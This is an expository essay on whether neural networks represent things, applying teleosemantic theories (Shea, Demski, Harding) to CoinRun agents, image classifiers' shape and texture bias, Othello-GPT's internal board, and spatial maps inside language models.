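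A new network's moves are close to random. As it plays, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, or *weights*, so that moves followed by more reward than the critic predicted become more likely. A disposition therefore persists because of its effects, which is what a selected function requires. Nicholas Shea's theory covers both natural selection, which works on a population, and training, which changes a single network.

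Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls an outcome a *stabilised function* of a system if producing it has systematically done one of three things:

- helped such systems to succeed in evolution,
- helped, through learning, to give the system its disposition to produce that outcome, or
- helped the system to stay in existence, if it is an organism.

A child who learns to clap because a parent smiles has acquired the function of making the parent smile, whatever the child's ancestors did. Shea adds that the system must produce the outcome *robustly*, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. An outcome that is both stabilised and robust is a *task function*. Deliberate design can replace stabilisation, but Shea sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because design depends on what the designer had in mind. An internal state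 represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system performs its task functions, without relying on some further correlation.

Reward doesn't seem to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, since both correlated perfectly with reward in CoinRun. Buckner objects to Dretske's theory of learning for this reason, arguing that reinforcement is sensitive only to how well something correlates with reward.

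Shea's account gives an answer because it depends on which outcome contributed directly to the behaviour persisting. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help explain why the behaviour persists, but only getting the grape explains it directly. Similarly, touching the coin triggered the 10 points, and reaching the end helped only because the coin was there. On this reading, the agent's task function was to get coins, and running past one is a failure.

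This seems right about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the agent represented coins. We can explain how the agent got them in training by appealing only to states that respond to pits and enemies, plus a tendency to go right. That tendency needn't represent a destination. So an agent that runs past a coin may be failing at its task without being wrong about where the coin is.

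The corner maze is a harder test for theories based on history. When 1% of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner, only reaching the cheese earned a reward in those levels, but the mouse still went to the corner. If the content of its state comes from what earned the reward, the state represents cheese while hardly responding to it. Neander would object, because the state responds mostly to the corner.

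The AI researcher Abram Demski uses a simpler formula in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, where the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect. This works well for the critic. Training adjusts the critic's estimate to match the reward that follows, so the estimate means future reward. At an end wall with no coin nearby, the estimate is high but no reward is coming, so we can say the critic is wrong without choosing between "coin" and "wall".

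The formula is less helpful for the actor, because training optimised its moves to earn reward, not to reflect anything. Its internal states may reflect the obstacles as a means of choosing good moves, but training never compared any of those states with a correct answer. The same is true of most units inside most networks.

### Identical weights, different histories

Suppose two programmers each train an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. One gives the agent 10 points for touching the coin, and the other gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. Both use the same starting weights and the same random numbers. Every reward arrives at the same moment in both runs, so the algorithm makes the same adjustments and the two networks end up with identical weights.

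The two agents will also behave identically in every possible level. But touching the coin caused the first agent's rewards, while reaching the end caused the second's. On Shea's account, the first agent seems to have the function of getting coins and the second the function of reaching the end, so when both run past a coin in the middle of a level, only the first has failed.

Two agents this similar could differ in this way, though some people will find that absurd. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and the difference matters. A harder objection is that content should help to explain what a system does. These two agents behave in the same way, so a difference in content between them couldn't explain any difference in behaviour.

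Whether Demski's formula allows the two networks to differ depends on what "optimised" means. If it refers to a process that actually happened, they may differ. If it means that the thing's structure is best explained by supposing that it serves some purpose, they can't. Demski regards this as more of a choice than a dilemma, since each option has a drawback. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will briefly form the marks "1+1=2". The structural reading, unlike the historical one, implies that these marks mean something.

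The historical reading has trouble with Swampman, an accidental copy of a person that has no past of its own. Defenders of this reading usually reply that such a creature doesn't exist. Demski cites David Papineau's comparison with the claim that water is H2O, which nobody refutes by imagining another liquid that behaves like water. Millikan argues that representations form a real kind, whose members resemble one another for a reason, and that Swampman resembles us only by accident. Neither reply helps with the two programmers, whose experiment doesn't depend on an improbable accident. A defender of the historical reading has to accept that the programmers' agents differ, or explain why the difference between the two reward programs doesn't matter.

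Shea argues that such a copy has no content until it has had feedback from the world. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembles a robot that always travels to one spot on the bench, and a random fault then makes it travel to a different spot. Nothing about the robot determines whether it is now failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But if the first spot has a charger that has been keeping the robot running, the change is a failure.

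A network might never get that feedback. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of the CoinRun agent, and nobody trained the network further, it would play as well as the original but wouldn't learn from playing. Staying in existence wouldn't give it content either, because Shea counts that only for organisms. On his account, the network would have no content of its own.

*What really lives in the swamp?*, an article forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, accepts Millikan's point but argues that Swampman is still useful. Neuroscientists test whether an animal needs part of its brain for a task by removing that part and seeing whether the animal can still do the task. Philosophers can test explanations in the same way, by imagining that history is removed and seeing which explanations still work.

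Without the CoinRun agent's history, we can still explain every move it makes from its weights and the pixels on the screen, but not why it tends to run right or why missing the coin counts as a failure. So we have a reason to treat the two programmers' agents differently if content has to explain success and failure, but not if it only has to explain the moves. Shea thinks content does have to explain success and failure, since we normally explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. James Diacoumis, a reader of Demski's post, prefers a view on which content depends on the present roles of the mechanisms that produce and use a state. On this view Swampman would have thoughts and the gas would not, but Diacoumis concedes that without history it may be unclear which user of the state matters.

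### Cat fur and cat shapes

Image classifiers, networks that learn to label photographs, have a similar problem. A photographed cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so in training a network can correctly answer "cat" by using either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, concluded that networks relied too much on texture. The researchers tested *convolutional* networks, which build up an answer from small patches of the image, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People mostly answered by shape and the networks by texture.

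Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question that test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose shape. Instead, they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

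| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. With basic training, it depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and much less on texture. Modern training greatly reduced its dependence on local shape, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

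Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a new test with clearer images and a different scoring method. The same ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. The newer OpenCLIP and DINOv2 model families relied more on shape. But *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), which also separates the two kinds of information, found that convolutional networks relied more on texture, while *transformers*, a newer type of network, were almost balanced. Researchers therefore still disagree about the older networks, but the old contrast between people and machines describes the newer ones poorly.

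Shape and texture are harder to separate than a coin and a wall. Shuffling the pieces of a picture adds edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture. A network's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers define the two properties.

Even a perfect separation would only show what the network uses to recognise cats. People rely heavily on shape, but they don't mean "cat-shaped thing" by "cat", and they will correct themselves if something they called a cat turns out to be a toy. A network could match people in every column of the table without its "cat" output representing cats.

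## Othello-GPT: the board or the list of moves

Othello-GPT is a small language model that receives only lists of moves in a board game, such as "F5, D6, C3". It never receives a picture of the board, the way an image classifier receives pictures of cats, but researchers have reconstructed the board from its internal activity.

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player puts a disc on an empty square to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal, so whether it is legal can depend on discs several squares away.

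Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with eight layers (successive stages of processing) to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square outside the centre, and they didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 0.01% after training on the random games, and 5.17% after training on the championship games. The network hadn't simply memorised games, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

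Othello-GPT might predict legal moves by keeping track of the board, or it might work from the list of moves in some other way. These are hard to tell apart because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the moves and the fixed rules determine a unique board at every step. Any state that tracks the board therefore also tracks something about the moves.

### Training a probe

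Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes, which they trained as follows:

1. Give the network the first part of many games, and record the activity of one layer after the last move. This is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Use an ordinary computer program to work out the real board, and label each record with the state of each square: black, white or empty.
3. Train a classifier on 80% of the records to predict the labels from the 512 numbers.
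4. Test it on the other 20%.

A *linear* probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Its error rate never fell below 20%. A *nonlinear* probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, and its error rate fell to 1.7%. When Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on a network with random weights, the error rate stayed above 25%.

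Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an obvious objection. The network's activity may preserve only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and use them to work out the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same worry about Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. The result with random weights weakens the objection, because a random network also preserves some information about the moves, and the probe couldn't get the board from that. But training might have made the list of moves easier for the probe to read.

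### Editing the board

A better test is to change the activity and see whether the predicted moves change to match. Li and colleagues did this one square at a time:

1. Give the network part of a game and choose a square, say E6, that holds a white disc.
2. At one of the middle layers, adjust the 512 numbers in small steps until the probe's output for E6 is "black". Each step replaces the activity x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step.
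3. Let the network compute its next layer. This partly undoes the change, because the network still draws on activity from earlier moves, so make the adjustment again at every later layer.
4. Count the legal moves on the edited board, take that many of the network's top predictions, and compare the two lists.

Li and colleagues counted one error for each legal move the network's predictions left out and each illegal move they included. On 1,000 boards that a legal game could reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

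When researchers edited the network's activity so that the probe read a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board. This would be unlikely if only the probe had worked out the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which you hear something calling out legal moves in your game, then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the caller was using the seeds to keep track. You could be more confident if you moved a seed and the calls changed accordingly, which is roughly what the edits do. Unlike the seeds, which anyone can see, the network's board can be seen only through a probe whose labels a researcher has chosen.

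### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the internal board was essentially nonlinear because linear probes had done badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the poor results to the way the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer.

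| Labels | Type of probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The low figure is about what we would expect from a probe that could recognise empty squares but not colours. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%. "Mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. To get from "mine" to a colour, a probe has to reverse its answer every time the turn changes. A nonlinear probe can do that, but a probe that only adds up numbers with fixed weights can't. So the objection about clever probes was partly right, because Li and colleagues' probe did some of the computation itself, though it was converting ownership into colour and not playing through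 the game.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers, taken from the linear probe, to the activity in each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 if they changed nothing. They also found components that collect information only from every other move, and so from only one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with the new labels works even on a network with a single layer.

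A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have reported that the network did not represent the board. A negative result from a probe therefore depends on the labels the probe was trained to predict. Even the labels "mine" and "yours" are imprecise, because Othello-GPT predicts both black's and white's moves and doesn't play for either side. "Belongs to whoever moves next" is more accurate than "mine".

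Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and they give an example in which even whether a representation counts as linear depends on the analyst. Suppose a network that calculates gravity contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who expects to find distance will call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But gravity depends on the square of the distance, so someone else could call it a linear representation of the quantity that matters. In Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" have at least some support that doesn't depend on which labels a person would find natural, since the edits work and some components follow one player's moves.

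Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs have just changed colour. When they removed that signal for one disc, the predictions moved most of the way towards the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. Measured against those moves, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

### Many local rules

A rival reading is that Othello-GPT has no unified board, only a large collection of rules about small groups of squares. The network's design is part of the case for this. A person following a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that a network of this type would need about as many layers as moves to do the same, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It therefore has to use shortcuts that run in parallel.

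*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such shortcut from earlier work. If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". This is often right, because a disc at A4 often traps the discs beside it, but the move may have trapped discs along a different line instead, and then other rules have to correct the error.

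Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still chose legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those neurons' activity with the trees' predictions, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons.

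They also tested individual patterns by taking positions where one particular line of discs made a move legal and switching off the neurons whose trees matched that line. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. So the neurons do what their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

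This is good evidence about how the network computes legal moves, but I don't think it counts against an internal board.

The questions in the trees are about which squares are mine, yours or empty, and Singh and colleagues got similar results when they took the answers from board probes rather than from the real game. They describe the earlier layers as building up the board and layers 5 and 6 as then applying rules to it. A board position is just the states of 64 squares, so it doesn't matter if the network arrives at them by many separate rules. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of small checks.

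Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. They compare this with biology, where researchers can study an organ or the cells in it without deciding which is real. Similarly, "board" and "local rules" can describe the same network at two levels.

The evidence for the local-rules reading is stronger late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. But the network still uses the board at this stage, because edits to its board representation after move 30 left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without them. It seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

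### Same board, different moves

The list of moves determines the board, but players can reach the same board by making moves in different orders. Researchers can use this to separate the two, because a network that relies on the board should make the same predictions whichever order the moves came in.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Vafa and colleagues. The network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games did not. The championship network would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had found the state of a square in this network with an error rate as low as 9.4%. Being able to read a board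 from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network treats a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it.

The opposite test needs the same moves to produce different boards, which requires changing the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed them in *MetaOthello*. In one of their variants, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. The researchers trained some networks on a single game and others on a mixture of two.

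Linear probes could recover the right board for each game. In the mixed networks, the games largely shared one internal board, and a probe trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. Many opening sequences are legal in two games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that registers which game is being played. By changing the activity there, they could switch which rules the network applied to the same moves. If the network had only a record of the moves, this switch could change only how later layers processed the record.

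They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's internal boards for the two games initially had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set of directions, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. The internal board therefore depends very little on what the moves are called.

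Two other recent studies bear less directly on the choice between board and moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. The agreement does show that the result isn't peculiar to one network, but seven models could also agree on a summary of the moves. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can distinguish legal from illegal moves, and can tell whether an illegal move is on an occupied square, traps nothing, or would have been legal for the other player. They also found that a score based on how far the activity shifts from one move to the next ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about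 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Both findings concern what information the activity carries, and Cao and colleagues leave the question of causes to later work.

### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the three conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation into tests for neural networks. For Othello-GPT, the task is predicting legal moves, and the property Z might be the state of square E6. We write h for the activity in some layer and g for a probe that turns h into probabilities for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

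Information is the easiest to test. The amount of information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the square beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity. A probe's expected loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, can't be lower than H(Z | h). So a probe with a low loss on new games guarantees that h carries a lot of information. For example, if a square is empty 53% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be mine or yours, H(Z) is about 1.47 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits would then show that h carries at least 1.37 bits. Othello-GPT clearly meets this condition, but so would a plain list of the moves, given a powerful enough probe.

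To test use, Harding asks what happens when an edit, a, makes the activity less informative about Z. The edit has to increase the uncertainty of the probe's output:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

This must hold for every successful probe that might plausibly read the activity the way later layers do. The edit must also leave the outputs of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. If the network then does its task worse, and in the way we would expect, it was using the information.

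Li et al. and Nanda et al. ran a slightly different test: they replaced one definite answer about a square with another instead of making the answer less certain. Their results are still what we would expect if the network uses the state of the square. Li et al. also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

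It is less certain that the edits changed nothing else. Harding notes that the method doesn't prevent an edit from changing other information. The low error counts suggest that the other squares were unaffected, because many of the predicted moves would have been wrong if an edit to E6 had scrambled its neighbours. But the counts don't show whether the edits also changed information about which moves had been played. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and penalising any edit that changes their outputs.

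For misrepresentation, the edit moves the activity towards the truth. If p is the true state of the square, the edit has to bring the probe's output closer to p:

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)),

where D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Again, other properties must stay nearly the same. If the correction improves the network's predictions in the expected way, the original activity misrepresented the square.

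The existing experiments show that correcting the network's board can in principle correct its moves. After Li and colleagues change E6 from white to black, the network predicts moves that are illegal on the real board, and changing E6 back should restore the right ones. A more convincing test would be to find a mistake that the network makes by itself, correct the square that the probe gets wrong, and see whether the illegal move disappears. The championship network makes enough errors for this test. Errors could also be studied near the end of the game, where Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58, and where Nanda and colleagues' probes become less accurate. But late in the game the network can often find legal moves without a complete board, so correcting the board might not help.

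*Representation in large language models* objects that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. Othello-GPT could represent the board correctly and still predict an illegal move because of a fault in a later layer, or represent one square incorrectly and still predict a legal move. The objection is fair against treating every illegal move as a misrepresentation, but Harding's test allows for it by requiring that correcting the square improves the prediction.

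Defining error is also a problem. Baker and colleagues describe a definition of misrepresentation by format, under which the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as the system's own. By that definition, Othello-GPT would misrepresent about a quarter of the squares if we asked about black and white, but hardly any if we asked about mine and yours. Harding's definition avoids this result because it depends on what later layers do with the activity.

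### Whether use breaks the tie

Harding doesn't claim that meeting all three conditions for the state of every square would settle what Othello-GPT's activity represents. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, and they give little guidance on how to choose between correlated properties. If nobody can change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activity represents.

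The way the later layers use the internal state does rule out the complete list of moves as what it represents. These layers respond correctly to boards that no legal game could reach, so no list of legal moves corresponds to those boards. The network trained on random games also treats a board the same way when the moves leading to it came in a different order, whereas a state that represented the whole list would have to preserve that order.

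But one could instead say that the activity represents a summary of the moves, with one entry for each square. In ordinary Othello, a square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to the one for "played", with a similarity of −0.86. "Empty" and "not yet played" therefore have the same cause and the same effect on the predictions. Similarly, a disc is "mine" exactly when the last move to place or flip it was one of mine. An edit that changes the disc's owner also changes this fact about its history, and an unreachable board is a set of such facts that could not all be true of one game.

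In the variant where trapped discs disappear, "empty" differs from "not yet played" because a square can become empty again. Probes can still identify the empty squares there, and in the mixed network a probe from ordinary Othello can be used to edit the network's representation of the variant's board. This suggests that the mixed network represents "empty" rather than "not yet played". It is weaker evidence about a network trained only on ordinary Othello, where a played square never becomes empty again, just as studying a frog raised on a new diet might tell us little about frogs in the wild.

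Theories of content differ on whether the network represents the board or the moves. The moves produce both the current board and the network's activity, but the board doesn't cause the activity, so a purely causal theory favours the moves. The same problem arose for the bacterium, because low-oxygen water doesn't turn its crystals. On Shea's theory, the content is whatever explains success without relying on a further correlation, and this favours the board. A move is legal because of where the discs are now, and a disc's history matters only because it determines whose disc it is.

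Shea's answer seems the better one, because it fits the way the later layers work and gives the simplest explanation of why the predictions are right. But "board" has to mean a position in a game, not a wooden board with discs on it, because a program generated the 20 million random games the network learned from without using any discs. Two people could share such a position just by calling out moves. The rules and the moves settle everything about it, so it can't turn out to be different from what they imply, whereas something shaped like a cat can turn out to be a toy.

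## Maps inside language models: places or text about places

Unlike an Othello position, a city can be somewhere other than where people say it is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text about the real world by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word).

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether language models contain a map of the world by trying to extract one. They used Llama-2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion adjustable weights, and the smaller Pythia models. Both are old now, but researchers still reuse the data and argue about the result.

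### Reading a map off names

Gurnee and Tegmark gave a model a name such as "Los Angeles", recorded each layer's activity at the last token of the name, and trained a linear probe to estimate latitude and longitude. If A holds the recorded activity, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates, the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training names, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They also trained probes to estimate dates, and tested every probe on new names. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the probe accounts for, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always guessed the average would score 0.

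| Names | Number | Probe estimates | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
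| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model. Results were weakest for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because few people write about most of its schools and bridges.

A high score doesn't prove that the model has a map, though. If the model only recorded which country each place is in, a probe could still score well by learning the coordinates of the middle of each country and assigning them to every place in that country. The information about where countries are would then be in the probe rather than the model.

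Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place in a missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than the place itself. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the average was 0.07 with the country included and 0.16 without it. The probe tended to get the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. When they left out a whole borough of New York, the score was 0.43, not much better than chance.

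The flat map is partly the researchers' choice. A forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, fits probes to three-dimensional coordinates instead and gets a globe. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses two of the datasets with the smallest Llama-2 model and finds curved arrangements of places and dates. We saw the same problem in Othello-GPT, where the choice between labels such as "black" and "mine" affected what the probes could find.

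### Whether the models use their maps

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single units whose activity closely tracks location or date. When they fixed one date unit at different values, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted different decades for a song, a film and a book in sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". Switching off one location unit worsened predictions about tropical climates the most. These tests show that the units affect the model's predictions, but not that the model uses anything like a map, which Gurnee and Tegmark left as a conjecture.

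Chen and colleagues tested the map more directly later in 2023, in an experiment that the philosopher Iwan Williams describes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). They trained probes on two other models, then pushed the activity for a city's name away from the values that the probes associated with the city's true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activity closer to those values helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

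Other researchers have studied the locations of objects described in a prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), steering the activity along a direction for "above" succeeded in all 100 test cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its probes for spatial variables reached an R² of only about 0.4. Replacing the activity in middle layers shifted the answers, but the spatial information was fragile and only weakly connected to the model's decisions. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a model trained on the relative positions of nearby places forms an overall map that matches the real one, but leaves open how the model uses that map.

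The most detailed evidence comes from Vafa and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models only on Manhattan taxi routes, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The best model, trained on random walks through the streets, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

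Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model from the inside and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from one layer's activity that the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They then tried moving the taxi:

1. Choose two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn from the same destination but need different turns to reach it.
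2. Give the model a route that ends at X.
3. In one layer, subtract the activity pattern for X and add the one for T.
4. Check whether the model now chooses the turn that leads from T to the destination.

In 200 cases, it did so 93% of the time. It did so only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections, and never without the edit. They also found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

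Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position, even though its map was good. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can replace it. Strengthening the correct signal after every turn raised the share of routes with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Othello-GPT lacked this kind of test, which corrects mistakes the network makes by itself. The improvement is good evidence that the network sometimes misrepresents where the taxi is.

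However, the part of this map most like Gurnee and Tegmark's has the least evidence of use. Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from the intersection patterns with an R² of 0.988, but they didn't show that the model uses them. A network with random weights also gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude, so even a fairly high R² may have little to do with what a network has learned.

### Text in the place of the retina

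A city can affect a language model's activity only through text, and text itself contains rough information about where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark cite studies going back to 2009 in which researchers recovered the locations of cities from word statistics, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and not very accurately.

In an invented example, newspapers mention towns A and B together 400 times, B and C together 400 times, and A and C together 100 times. If writers tend to mention nearby towns together, B is probably between A and C. Multidimensional scaling, a standard method, does this for many places at once by finding positions whose distances best fit a table of similarities. The resulting map may be upside down or a mirror image, because the table contains no compass directions.

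A study by Louwerse and Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth. A model trained on enough Tolkien might therefore develop a map that a probe could read, even though there is no real place for the map to track.

This is horizontal indeterminacy again, with text in the role of the retina. A frog's cell responds to a fly only through a pattern of light, and a language model responds to Warsaw only through words. But this chain has an extra link, since people write what they believe, or at least what they want to say. So a state that seems to represent places might represent:

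- where the places are,
- what people believe about where they are, or
- how people use the words for them.

Williams gives a case that separates the first from the other two. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still links Poland with Warsaw is now wrong about Poland but right about what most people believe and write. Another of his examples can separate the second from the third. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, even if they know Canberra is the capital. A state that pairs Australia with Sydney could fit how people use the words but not what they believe.

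### What pre-training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could refer to anything in the world without borrowing their meaning from the people who interpret them. They named the problem after an older one about symbols, the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word and find more unknown words, but seems to have no way to get from the words to the things they refer to.

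Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals usually follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one of the people in the other's place. It may say sensible things about coconuts, but it has never come across one and has had no way to connect the signal with the fruit.

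Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is mistaken. On their version of teleosemantics, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. The information can come through text, as it does when people learn about distant places by reading. The harder question is whether training a model on text can select for states that carry information about the world.

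The first stage, *pre-training*, adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Only the text affects this score. If the text says that Lyon is north of Paris, a model that predicts "north" gets a better score than one that predicts "south", even though Lyon is south of Paris.

The argument that such training selects for facts about words is easiest to follow in an older, simpler system, Word2Vec. This 2013 algorithm represents each word with a list of numbers, called a *word embedding*, and adjusts the lists until it can predict which words appear near which. In a common version, the probability that word c appears near word w is proportional to exp(u · v), where u and v are the lists for c and w, and u · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar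 lists.

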